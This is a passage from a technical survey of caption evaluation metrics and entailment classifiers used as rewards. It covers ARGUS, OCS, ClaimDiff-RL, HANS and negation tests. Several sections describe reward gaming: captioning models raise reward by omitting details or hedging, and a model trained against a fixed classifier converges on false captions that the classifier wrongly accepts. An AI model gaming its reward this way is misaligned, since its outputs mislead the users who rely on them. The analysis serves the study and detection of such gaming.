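*D*(*i*, *j*) is the lowest total penalty found for the first *i* sentences when sentence *i* is matched to reference sentence *j*. *V* is the number of earlier actions matched to reference sentences after *j*. Matching an action to the wrong reference sentence adds a penalty of 1, the same as ten reversed pairs, so the program does this only when an action is badly out of place.

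Finally, ARGUS divides the total cost by the highest possible cost. For *n* sentences, of which *d* are entailed actions, the *hallucination cost* is

$$\frac{\min_j D(n,j)}{(n-d) + \lambda\, d(d-1)/2} \times 100\%$$

Suppose a caption has ten sentences, of which three fail the check and four are entailed actions. If two of those actions are in the wrong order, the total cost is 3.1. The maximum is 6 + 0.6 = 6.6, so the hallucination cost is 3.1 / 6.6, or 47%. This is higher than the 30% of sentences that failed because the denominator largely leaves out correct actions.

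The *omission cost* reverses the roles of the human caption and the candidate. Each sentence in the human caption becomes a hypothesis and counts as an omission if the candidate doesn't entail it.

Rawal and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 videos averaging 26 seconds. They ran the five proprietary models in February 2025, and newer generations have since replaced them. Gemini-2.0-Flash had the lowest hallucination cost, at 41%, followed by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at about 44%. A small version of InternVL2 had the highest, at 80%. LLaVA-Next-Video DPO, an open model with extra training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, came close to the leaders at 45%. But its omission cost was 85%, compared with about 60% for Gemini-2.0-Flash. It made few false statements partly because it left out most of the human caption's content.

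Most models omitted more than they hallucinated. Across models, the two costs had a correlation of 0.65, so models that did better on one tended to do better on the other. About two thirds of the hallucination errors were undetermined and one third were contradictions, so a reward that penalizes only contradiction, like the fidelity term in MOCHa, would miss most of them. Order errors made up at most 4% of the total cost, partly because λ is small and partly because weak models describe too few actions correctly to get their order wrong.

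To check the judge, 26 graduate students watched clips and said whether they agreed with its verdict on each sentence. On average, they agreed with 91.26% of the verdicts per clip. The students saw the verdicts first, which may have raised the figure. Most disagreements were about visual details that the judge had marked as hallucinations but the students considered correct. GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the captioning models being ranked, but this probably made little difference, because four other language models ranked the captioning models almost exactly as GPT-4o did, with correlations of at least 0.92.

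*CapRiCorn-1K* (2026) reports separate scores for newer models, though on a different scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 42.5 for accuracy and 53.3 for coverage on videos with sound that last up to ten minutes. In a version of the test without sound, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy falls from 23.3 on videos of up to two minutes to 9.0 on those over eight minutes, and its coverage falls from 40.6 to 20.1.

### How averaging hides a serious error

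Splitting a caption into claims makes each error visible, but averaging the results can hide it again. Suppose a caption contains twenty claims about a street scene, and nineteen are true. The false one is that a van hit a cyclist, when the van stopped in time. Precision is 19/20, so this error lowers precision by 5 percentage points, the same amount as a wrong jacket colour would.

One false claim among *k* gives a precision of 1 − 1/*k*, the same arithmetic as for a wrong word in ROUGE-L. Checking claims is still an improvement, because a true paraphrase no longer loses points for its wording. But a model can still raise its score by adding safe claims to a caption that contains a false one. For example, adding sixteen true claims to a caption with three true claims and one false one raises its precision from 0.75 to 0.95.

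Combining precision with recall weakens the penalty further. If recall is 0.6 with or without the error, F1 falls only from 0.750 to 0.735. In ARGUS, one false sentence out of twenty carries a 5% penalty if all twenty are visual descriptions, and 5.5% if all twenty are actions and the other nineteen are correct and in order.

AutoDQ's limit of ten events does not solve the problem. If the language model picks ten of twenty events at random, it has a 50% chance of including the false one. Including it lowers the score by 10%, so the average reduction is 5%.

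One remedy is to fail the whole caption if any claim is false. Another is to give serious errors more weight. A third is to report separate counts of false claims and missing facts, without dividing by length. The table compares them for a scene with twenty facts worth mentioning, assuming each false claim replaces a true one. The severity total counts a minor error as 1 and a serious error as 10.

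| Caption | Precision | Whole-caption check | Severity total | False claims | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 claims, one serious error | 0.95 | fail | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 claims, one minor error | 0.95 | fail | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 claims, three minor errors | 0.85 | fail | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 claims, no errors | 1.00 | pass | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Failing the whole caption for one false claim makes every error count, but it brings back the problem of the single label. It also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, an entirely true caption with five claims passes 77% of the time, and one with twenty claims passes 36% of the time.

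CHAIRₛ, the share of captions with a hallucinated object, is a measure of this kind. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* reports results for InstructBLIP, an image captioning model from 2023. When the model was prompted for a short caption, 2.4% of the objects it mentioned were hallucinated, and 3.1% of its captions had at least one such object. For detailed descriptions, the figures were 27.0% and 60.9%.

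Of the three remedies, only severity weights distinguish the van error from the jacket error, but someone has to decide which errors are serious. Separate counts don't distinguish them, but they show that the five-claim caption leaves out fifteen facts. That caption ranks first in all the other columns of the table.

### Earning reward by saying less

Rawal and colleagues point out that a model can avoid all falsehoods by producing an empty caption. Training can push a model in that direction by leading it to omit uncertain details, as happened with MOCHa's model when Ben-Kish and colleagues removed the safeguards.

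The *Object Consistency Score* (OCS), from the paper with the InstructBLIP figures, is meant to prevent this. The reward 1 − CHAIRᵢ, which a model can raise by naming fewer objects, measures only precision. OCS is instead the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If a caption names *n* objects, of which *t* are among the *N* objects in the image, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{t}{n}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{t}{N}, \qquad \text{OCS} = \frac{2t}{n+N}$$

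The researchers trained InstructBLIP with each reward, along with a penalty for drifting from the original model, and tested it on COCO:

| Reward | Precision | Recall | Captions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.9% | 71.3% | 60.9% |
| 1 − CHAIRᵢ | 93.7% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| OCS | 93.2% | 70.2% | 17.8% |

The CHAIR reward produced the lowest hallucination rate, but its captions named only a fifth of the objects in the images. OCS raised precision almost as much and left recall nearly unchanged. The drift penalty alone was evidently too weak to prevent the omissions.

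The formulas explain the difference. Suppose the model considers adding an object that is in the image with probability *q*. The expected precision rises only if

$$\frac{t+q}{n+1} > \frac{t}{n}, \qquad \text{that is, if } q > \text{precision}$$

A model with a precision of 93% should therefore add an object only if it is more than 93% sure. Each doubtful object that it drops raises its precision, and with it the standard for the objects that remain. For OCS, the condition is

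$$\frac{2(t+q)}{n+1+N} > \frac{2t}{n+N}, \qquad \text{that is, if } q > \frac{\text{OCS}}{2}$$

The trained model's precision and recall give an OCS of about 0.80, so naming any object that is more than 40% likely to be present raises its expected score. OCS therefore stops the model from saying too little by rewarding some guesses.

The same reasoning applies roughly to AutoDQ, which *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026) tests as a training reward for describing short dramas. If the reward is F1 and the model scores 0.4, adding an event raises the expected reward when the event has more than a 20% chance of matching a reference event that the caption doesn't already cover.

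OCS only penalizes omissions of content that it measures. After training, the average caption shrank from 110 to 81 tokens (words or parts of words), which the researchers attribute mainly to the loss of redundant or hallucinated details. In one example, the original caption has a skier passing orange flags on a slope with a snowboarder, spectators, trees and a chairlift. The trained model's caption omits the last four, which were hallucinated, but it also omits the flags, which the researchers did not mark as false. Flags are not among COCO's 80 object types, so leaving them out did not lower the caption's OCS.

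### Rewards based on differences between captions

*ClaimDiff-RL* extends this idea to any kind of claim about an image. Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference caption and also acts as the judge, comparing the model's caption with the reference. It lists the differences, checks each against the image and records which caption is wrong, if either is. Leaving out an important detail counts as an error. Each error has a severity from 1 to 3.

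For a caption with *D* differences from the reference, the *actor-only* reward is

$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of the severity weights of the model's errors}}{w_{\max}\, D}$$

Here *w*_max is the highest severity weight. A second version, the *relative* reward, subtracts the reference's errors from the model's, so the reward also rises when the model is right and the reference is wrong. If there are no differences, the reward is a fixed neutral value, because a maximum reward would favour short, noncommittal captions.

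Claims on which the captions agree don't enter *D*, so they can't dilute an error. If the only difference is a false claim of the highest severity, the actor-only reward is 0, however many correct claims the caption also contains. Harmless differences do dilute the error, and with nineteen of them it again lowers the reward by 5%.

The severity levels don't separate the van error from the jacket error either. Level 3 is for false claims, level 2 for missing or incomplete details, and level 1 for matters of style. A nonexistent collision and a wrong colour are both false claims, so both would normally be level 3. The weights mainly determine how much a false claim counts relative to an omission, as an experiment with the relative reward shows. The two right-hand columns give averages per image on 160 images with human captions.

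| Weights for levels 1, 2 and 3 | False claims | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 (default) | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

From the first row to the last, false claims fell by 0.86 and missing facts rose by 0.43, or one extra omission for every two errors removed. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the captions are for, but developers can at least see it when they decide.

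A single overall score hides it. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on a *holistic* reward, for which the judge simply rated each caption from 0 to 10. Hallucinations fell quickly, but captions became much shorter and missing facts increased, especially when the judge had no reference caption. The judge's instructions may have contributed, since they said to penalize hallucination more than omission. The effect also appears on a separate test of captioning skills:

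| Training | Average F1 | Objects | Number of objects | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 81.2 | 44.1 | 57.9 |
| Holistic reward, no reference | 65.8 | 74.8 | 31.1 | 55.6 |
| Holistic reward, with reference | 67.9 | 79.8 | 37.0 | 57.2 |
| ClaimDiff-RL, actor-only | 69.3 | 79.5 | 45.6 | 59.0 |
| ClaimDiff-RL, relative | 71.5 | 82.8 | 49.8 | 64.2 |

Both holistic rewards made the model worse on all four measures. The relative reward improved all four, while the actor-only reward changed the average only slightly.

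A model can also say less by hedging, since writing "possibly red" or "red or orange" is less risky than committing to a colour. The judge counts such phrases as errors when the image is clear, and a separate penalty multiplies the reward by about 0.9 for each hedge beyond one per 90 words. Without this penalty, the rate of hedging phrases rose from 0.89% to 1.75% of words. False claims also rose slightly, from 1.52 to 1.60 per image, so the extra hedging did not make the captions more accurate.

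*Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar balance between precision and recall for video. Its model has the best precision and F1 on DREAM-1K among the open models compared, but its recall is 4.5 points lower than Qwen3-VL-235B's. Qwen3-VL-235B is about eight times larger, so the gap doesn't show that the training caused omissions.

The figures for false claims and missing facts in ClaimDiff-RL depend heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the training references, supplied the rewards and judged the results. Three experts checked about 300 of its labels and found 87% correct. When GPT-5.2 judged the same captions, its counts per image correlated with Gemini's at 0.537 for false claims but only 0.334 for missing facts. Missing facts are harder to judge because the judge must first decide what the caption should have mentioned. Gemini found 0.80 missing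 facts per image when it had the human caption for comparison, but 0.44 in the same captions without it.

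## Where the entailment classifier itself goes wrong

An entailment check can correct an overlap metric only if its verdicts depend on more than shared words. The classifier in CIDEnt learned from SNLI, where shared words predict the label well. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. Since the three labels are about equally common, predicting entailment whenever all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise is right for 96% of the pairs where they do. A classifier that learned this rule would do well on SNLI's test pairs and still accept "a man chases a dog" when the reference is "a dog chases a man".

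### HANS: a test on which shared words mislead

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test set called HANS to find out whether classifiers rely on such rules. It covers three: that a premise entails any sentence made from its words, any unbroken run of its words, and any complete clause or phrase inside it. For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates on which the rule gives the right label and five on which it gives the wrong one. A program filled each template with 1,000 different sets of words, producing 30,000 pairs. In one pair, the premise is "The doctors visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer visited the doctors". Both sentences are plausible, so knowing who usually visits whom doesn't help.

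HANS merges neutral and contradiction into one label, non-entailment, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows results for four classifiers trained on MNLI. The last three columns cover only the pairs where the rule is wrong.

| Classifier | MNLI test | Same words | Unbroken run | Clause or phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
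| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

The same classifiers scored between 93% and 100% on the pairs where the rules are right, because they labelled nearly everything as entailed. BERT misclassified every pair with swapped subject and object, although it does process word order. People also find the test pairs harder than MNLI's, but crowdworkers labelled 76% of them correctly and were equally accurate on both labels.

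Pasunuru and Bansal's classifier is based on decomposable attention, although McCoy and colleagues tested the version without word order. ESIM has access to word order and did no better, so the partial word-order information in Pasunuru and Bansal's version may not have helped much.

The classifier therefore shares the overlap metrics' fault on only some critical errors. A caption with swapped roles passes both kinds of check, and so does one that recombines true parts, such as "a man is holding a dog" for the reference "a man is holding a baby and a woman is holding a dog". But a wrong object or action usually adds a word that isn't in the reference, and then these rules no longer favour entailment. This fits Chen and Eger's results, in which two newer classifiers reached about 92% on planted content errors, most of which were wrong, added or missing words.

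McCoy and colleagues blame the training data more than the models. MNLI's training set has 2,158 pairs that support the same-words rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a classifier can learn a separate rule about negation and keep the same-words rule. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training set, about 8% of MNLI's size, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on all three kinds of pair. Decomposable attention reached only 26% on the same-words pairs, because it ignores word order and some of those pairs cannot be solved without it.

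The repair did not always extend to new sentence types. When the only passive sentences in the added pairs were non-entailed, BERT got every entailed passive wrong, apparently having replaced one shortcut with another. Results also vary by chance between training runs. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports that BERT's accuracy on non-entailed same-words pairs ranged from 5% to 55% across runs with similar accuracy on MNLI. For swapped subjects and objects, the range was 0% to 66%. Researchers therefore can't tell from a classifier's score on ordinary test pairs whether that particular copy will catch a swap.

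### Labels that the hypothesis gives away

A second weakness comes from how crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI's two test sets it reached 53.9% and 52.3%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network and got 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI.

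Certain words give the label away. Poliak and colleagues counted how often a word's commonest label applied in SNLI:

| Word in the hypothesis | Commonest label | Share | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| instrument | entailment | 90% | 20 |
| tall | neutral | 93% | 44 |
| nobody | contradiction | 100% | 52 |
| sleeping | contradiction | 88% | 108 |
| cat | contradiction | 84% | 49 |
| no | contradiction | 84% | 31 |

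Workers had to write three sentences quickly, and they kept using the same tricks. For a true caption, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument". For a possible one, they added a detail. For a false one, they used a negation, said the person was sleeping, or wrote about a cat, since many of the photographs show dogs. Gururangan and colleagues trace some of these habits to the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true caption. Both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment.

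Such a bias can produce a correct verdict for the wrong reason. Among SNLI's hypotheses in general, the odds of contradiction are 1 to 2. Among those containing "no", they are 84 to 16, so the word alone multiplies the odds by 10.5. Suppose that a classifier would otherwise give a caption a 10% probability of contradiction, and that it treats "no" as independent evidence. The probability then rises to 54%:

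$$\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times 10.5 = 1.17, \qquad \frac{1.17}{1 + 1.17} = 0.54$$

A classifier that treats "no" as a sign of contradiction would correctly reject "no man is playing basketball" when the reference describes a man playing, but it would also reject that caption if the court were empty. It would wrongly reject "a dog with no collar is running" when the reference says that the dog has no collar. Real classifiers combine words in more complicated ways, but a test made up only of false negations can't show whether a classifier interprets negation correctly or just associates "no" with contradiction. CIDEnt could then penalize the true caption as much as the false one. A model trained on that reward would learn to avoid negation altogether, even when the main thing to describe is an absence.

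Caption length also biases the classifier. Half of SNLI's hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, and about half of those with five words or fewer are entailed. The classifier therefore favors short, general captions over detailed ones even before it compares them with the reference. Entailment already favors vague captions, and this bias adds to that effect.

Gururangan and colleagues tested how far full classifiers depend on these cues by splitting the test pairs according to whether the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled them correctly. Decomposable attention scored 92.4% on the pairs that classifier got right and 69.4% on the rest. The lower score is still well above chance, so the model had learned more than the cues, but its overall score of 84.7% overstates its ability to judge entailment.

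### Tests of negation

Ordinary test sets are a poor measure of how well a model handles negation. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) found few negations in eight popular corpora, and a model could often ignore those and still be right. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025) describes a test by Hossain and colleagues (2020) in which the negation matters. Hossain's team took 500 pairs from each of three corpora, including SNLI and MNLI, and negated the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both. People then labelled the 4,500 new pairs.

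Applied to "a man is playing basketball" and "a man is playing a sport", the procedure gives these pairs:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| a man is playing basketball | a man is playing a sport | entailment |
| a man is not playing basketball | a man is playing a sport | neutral |
| a man is playing basketball | a man is not playing a sport | contradiction |
| a man is not playing basketball | a man is not playing a sport | neutral |

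The rule that negation means contradiction gets only one of the three new pairs right. The last row is the hardest because negation reverses the direction of entailment. "Not playing a sport" entails "not playing basketball", but a man who isn't playing basketball may be playing tennis. Replacing a specific term with a more general one therefore keeps a true positive caption true but can make a true negative one false.

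Classifiers and early language models did badly on entailment pairs involving negation. *A Question-Answer Driven Approach to Reveal Affirmative Interpretations from Verbal Negations* (2022) tested whether models could infer the positive statement that a negated sentence implies. Models trained on MNLI scored about 46% lower on these pairs than on ordinary test pairs, and those trained on SNLI scored about 51% lower. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) found that language models scored poorly on most entailment tests involving negation. Larger models did hardly better, even when they were told in the prompt that the task was about negation.

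Small models can learn these patterns from suitable examples. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, report that BERT-style models exceed 99% on several parts of two negation tests after training on the tests' own training pairs. This does not show that the models would handle a different pattern. Most such work covers only "not", "n't" and "never", but Tan and Blanco's collection has 214 negative expressions, including "without", "no longer" and words with negative prefixes such as "unable". This wider range matters for captions, which are more likely to mention a cyclist without a helmet than to deny that a man is playing basketball.

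### The assumption of a single scene

SNLI's labels assume that both sentences describe the same event, so "a man is playing football" contradicts "a man is playing basketball". Bowman and colleagues noted that without this assumption hardly any pair of sentences would be a contradiction, but that applying it to every pair would make "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradict "I had a sandwich for lunch today". They avoided most of the difficulty by asking for several captions of one photograph. A worker given "A dog is lying in the grass" could assume that this was the most prominent dog in the picture and probably the only one.

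The assumption that both captions describe the same event is right for a short clip of one man with one ball, and it lets an entailment check catch the wrong sport. It is less safe for a sports hall with two games in progress, or for a long video in which the man plays basketball and later football. Both captions can then be true, but a classifier trained on SNLI may well label them contradictory. This removes some of the advantage of MOCHa's reward, which penalizes only contradiction in order to spare true additions, because a true statement about a second man can be classified as a false statement about the first.

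In other kinds of text, two similar sentences often describe different events. A news summary may report one arrest in Leeds and another in York. Agreement among annotators doesn't show that two sentences describe the same event, because people can share a convention that doesn't fit the facts. Williams and colleagues expected annotators to disagree about which events were the same across MNLI's genres, but MNLI's annotators agreed almost as often as SNLI's because they had all adopted the same reading of the task.

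### Numbers, rare objects and unfamiliar text

In one SNLI example, the premise has a woman "talking to two men on a loading dock" and the entailed hypothesis is "There are at least three people on a loading dock." A classifier should add one and two to reach this label, but "least" goes with entailment in 90% of the uses that Poliak and colleagues counted, so it can get the label right without adding anything. The same shortcut would favour entailment for "at least five people", which the premise doesn't support. A number can also be read as "at least" or "exactly". Three dogs running logically entails that two dogs are running, but someone who reads "two dogs are running" in a caption expects to see exactly two.

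Classifiers have trouble with rare objects because the training data has too few examples of them. SNLI has about 37,000 distinct words. A classifier can learn from many of its pairs that a person on a couch isn't running through a field, but from few or none that an oboe isn't a bassoon. For objects like these, it probably has to rely on general word similarity, which is also what led BERTScore to give partial credit for the wrong sport.

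A whole domain can also differ from a classifier's training data, which is probably why the classifier trained only on MNLI did poorly on SNLI's captions and why Miura and colleagues had to add examples from radiology reports. A classifier's published accuracy therefore applies to text like its training pairs, and should hold better for one-sentence captions of everyday photographs than for a 90-word description of a surgical video.

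### Current language models as judges

Current language models have largely overcome the older failures on short, clear pairs. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, trained BERT on MNLI and again found that it labelled 94.7% of the HANS pairs as entailed, for an accuracy of 52%. GPT-4o, with no examples in its prompt, reached 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI. Some of the remaining errors on MNLI are debatable. *Lost in Inference* examined 40 pairs for which the largest Llama 3.1 model gave the "wrong" label, and all 40 were open to interpretation.

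*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) offers a more direct test, using new pairs made from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, so that no model could have been trained on them. For 148 of the pairs, the instructions ruled out the best-known giveaways, such as negation in contradictions. Eight language models labelled between 93% and 98% of these correctly. The pairs were fairly easy, because Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only those whose human label matched the intended one, and most had a single annotator. But a model that depended on giveaways could not have scored so high.

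The models can still use the giveaways when they lack better evidence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all the nouns, which turns "a man is playing basketball" into "a is playing". They then calculated the share of above-chance performance that remained:

$$R = 100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{no nouns}} - \tfrac{1}{3}}{s_{\text{full}} - \tfrac{1}{3}}$$

Here *s* is accuracy, and 1/3 is the accuracy of guessing among three labels. For Qwen3.8-27B, *R* was 72 on new pairs written in MNLI's style and 47 on those without giveaways, which corresponds to accuracies of about 81% and 63%. All eight models scored higher on the pairs with giveaways. The difference reversed in the seven models tested with only nouns and verbs left, because this removes words such as "no" and "never". A judge of captions always has the nouns, so the bias should matter less for captions. It could return where the nouns help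 little, for instance because they name objects that the model has little information about.

A good entailment classifier should label a hypothesis "neutral" when the premise is irrelevant. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) replaced the premise in each of 279 pairs of mathematical sentences with "Right adjoints preserve limits", and four language models labelled essentially every hypothesis neutral. A classifier that used only the hypothesis would have kept its original labels, because its input would not have changed.

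Results on negation depend on the task. In *Not What You Meant* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every item correctly when given artificial sets of rules in which the right conclusion depends on how one interprets negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" On questions whose ordinary version they had answered correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer to the negated version 52% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time. Among the models Yoon and colleagues could inspect, repetition was more common when the model had been more confident of its original answer. These rates don't carry over to caption checking, because an entailment judge only has to choose a label, not name a city other than Madrid, but they are a reason to include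 negated captions when testing a judge.

The classifier can also be inconsistent. Contradiction should hold in both directions, but *Math Natural Language Inference* found that about one in ten of the models' contradictions disappeared when the two sentences were swapped. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a judge model assessed twice whether the premises were true and the conclusion followed in 200 chains of reasoning, and its final label was the same in 81.5% of cases. Captions are easier to judge, and graduate students agreed with 91% of GPT-4o's verdicts in ARGUS. But a caption may still pass one run and fail the next, and a researcher who runs the judge only once won't notice.

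Accuracy varies widely between models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on whether conclusions followed logically from two premises. Six were right more than 95% of the time and five less than 70%, including a small Llama model at 51.9%. Training requires millions of entailment judgements, so cost pushes developers towards small models, which are the most likely to still have the old faults.

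### How often a flag is right

Even an accurate classifier raises many false alarms when false captions are rare. Let *f* be the share of captions that are false, *s* the share of false captions that the classifier flags, and *a* the share of true captions that it flags by mistake. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged caption really is false is

$$P(\text{false}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{s f}{s f + a(1-f)}$$

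Pasunuru and Bansal's classifier accepted 92% of the entailed pairs in SNLI, which gives *a* = 0.08. The rate at which it flags false captions, also 92%, is an assumption, as are the shares of false captions in the first column.

| Assumed share of false captions | False captions flagged, per 1,000 | True captions flagged, per 1,000 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 460 | 40 | 92% |
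| 20% | 184 | 64 | 74% |
| 10% | 92 | 72 | 56% |
| 5% | 46 | 76 | 38% |
| 2% | 18 | 78 | 19% |

When 5% of captions are false, most of the classifier's flags are wrong. Catching every false caption would raise the share of correct flags only from 38% to 40%, because the wrong flags come from true captions, which are far more numerous. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 8% to 2% would raise that share to 71%.

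The same assumptions give a rough estimate for CIDEnt. On MSR-VTT, about 30% of the captions failed the check after training on CIDEr and 17% after training on CIDEnt. If the classifier flags 92% of false captions and 8% of true ones, the share of false captions fell from 26% to 11%, and the share of flags that were right fell from 80% to 58%. The better the captioning model becomes, the less a flag means. (Taking the highest score among 20 references makes false alarms rarer and misses more common, so the true figures will differ.)

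False alarms do more harm to a person who reads the flags one by one than to training. Under these assumptions, CIDEnt's penalty of 0.45 takes an average of 0.036 from a true caption's score and 0.414 from a false one's, however rare false captions are. Training therefore still favours true captions on average. But the false alarms aren't random. If they fall mainly on captions with negations or unusual details, the model learns to leave those out.

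### Training against a fixed classifier

A classifier with fixed weights gives the same pair of sentences the same probabilities every time, so its mistakes on that pair don't cancel out over many samples, as random mistakes tend to. If it wrongly accepts a false caption, it does so whenever the model produces that caption, and training can reinforce the mistake.

A reward with a drift penalty, like MOCHa's, allows a calculation of how far this could go. Let *r*(*x*) be the reward without the penalty, β the weight of the penalty and π₀ the starting model. The captioning model that maximizes the expected total reward is

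$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

If one caption's reward is Δ higher than another's, training to this optimum multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by *e*^(Δ/β). With MOCHa's β of 0.06, an advantage of 0.28 multiplies it by about 106. Suppose that 90% of a model's captions for an image are true and receive equal rewards, 9% are false captions that the classifier catches, and 1% are copies of one false caption that it accepts. If that caption's reward is 0.28 higher than the true ones', perhaps because it uses the annotators' stock phrases, its share would grow from 1% to about 54%. Real training stops well before this optimum, but the model would soon generate the caption, since 10 samples for the image have about a 10% chance of including it.

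The known shortcuts suggest that such captions would rearrange words likely to appear in the reference, use general terms such as "people" and "outdoors", stay short and avoid negation. Some would be false and others merely uninformative, like those MOCHa's model produced when trained without the adequacy reward.

Deliberate searches have already found many mistakes in entailment classifiers. For the Adversarial NLI collection (ANLI), annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong classifiers. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's comparison, a RoBERTa classifier scored 87.8% on MNLI, while a larger version whose training data included ANLI's own training pairs scored only 56.1% on ANLI. The best of the eight language models, Grok 4.7, reached 77.9%. ANLI's annotators targeted older classifiers, so a search aimed at a current model could find weaknesses that this score doesn't reflect. On the other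 hand, training only shifts a captioning model towards captions that receive a higher reward, whereas annotators deliberately try to fool the classifier.

This kind of exploitation is not inevitable. In Roit and colleagues' experiment with summaries, the human raters' acceptance rate rose almost as much as the classifier's. To detect exploitation, developers need to compare the classifier's judgments with human ratings, or at least with those of a second classifier not used in the reward. The second classifier should have different training data, because two classifiers trained on SNLI are likely to accept the same false captions. Developers can also take the false captions that the classifier accepted, add them to its training data and continue training, as McCoy and colleagues did with the HANS pairs. However, BERT's failure on passive sentences shows that a repair can introduce a new shortcut.

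## What reference captions leave out, and checks against the image

A text-only classifier compares a caption with a reference that someone wrote, not with the scene. The table shows the consequences for the reference "a man is playing basketball", assuming the reference is true and the classifier always chooses the right label. CIDEnt's rule rejects neutral captions, while MOCHa's fidelity reward lets them pass.

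| Detail in the candidate | In the scene | Reference settles it | Label | CIDEnt's rule | MOCHa's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| playing basketball | true | yes | entailment | right | right |
| playing football | false | yes | contradiction | right | right |
| with his brother | true | no | neutral | wrong | right |
| with his brother | false | no | neutral | right | wrong |

The last two rows contain the same two texts, so a classifier that reads only the texts must misjudge one of the rows, however well it is trained. It can only judge by plausibility, for example that a hoop is more likely than a brother. Suppose the reference leaves 40% of a caption's details undecided, and 70% of those are true. A classifier with perfect labels then misjudges 28% of all details if it rejects these neutral details and 12% if it accepts them.

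### Correct details marked as hallucinations

Lian, Ding and colleagues (2025) found this problem in *Describe Anything* when testing a model that describes a chosen region of an image or video. In one test, GPT-4o sees a reference caption but not the video, and rates each description from 1 to 5 on four criteria, including freedom from hallucination. For one clip, the reference describes a short-haired man in a black jacket who seems to be reporting the news. The model also described his gestures and changing expression, and GPT-4o gave it a 1 for hallucination because the reference mentioned neither. Lian and colleagues say both details were correct.

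The same example contains a discrepancy that the paper doesn't discuss. The model described the man as wearing a denim shirt with rolled-up sleeves, while the reference described a black jacket, so one of them is probably wrong. GPT-4o's explanation mentions only the gestures and expressions.

Lian and colleagues report that their model often added correct details that the reference lacked, but they give no count. Other scores from the test support their concern. Elysium-7B had the best hallucination score, 3.59, but scored only 0.30 for describing appearance and 0.02 for describing changes over time. Its captions apparently contained few hallucinations because they described almost nothing. Training Lian and colleagues' model on captions from the same source as the test raised its hallucination score from 2.58 to 3.09. Some of that gain may come from the model learning which details the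 annotators tend to mention.

DLC-Bench replaces the reference caption with 892 questions about 100 image regions. Models drafted the questions and people checked them against the images. A small language model reads the description and answers the questions. For a stove whose control panel is at the back, a description earns a point for placing the panel correctly, gets nothing for leaving it out, and loses a point for placing it elsewhere. Other questions deduct a point for likely mistakes, such as calling the cooktop an induction cooktop. Details that no question covers don't affect the score, whether they are correct or invented.

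Asking more questions about each image leaves fewer gaps. Huang and colleagues generated an average of 74 questions per image for CapProbe, covering the background as well as the main objects. Their reader can also answer "uncertain", which helps distinguish a caption that omits a fact from one that gets it wrong.

### Mistakes in the references

References can also be wrong. In *EMScore*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2021) asked three people to rate how well each of 18,000 captions fitted its video, from 1 to 5. Captions that people had written for the video averaged 4.75, but the raters were generous, since captions taken from other videos still averaged between 3.79 and 3.92. Many newer references come from models, as Huang and colleagues point out, and those can contain hallucinations.

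When the reference caption is mistaken, the first two rows of the table are reversed, so the entailment check labels a correct caption a contradiction and a caption that repeats the mistake an entailment.

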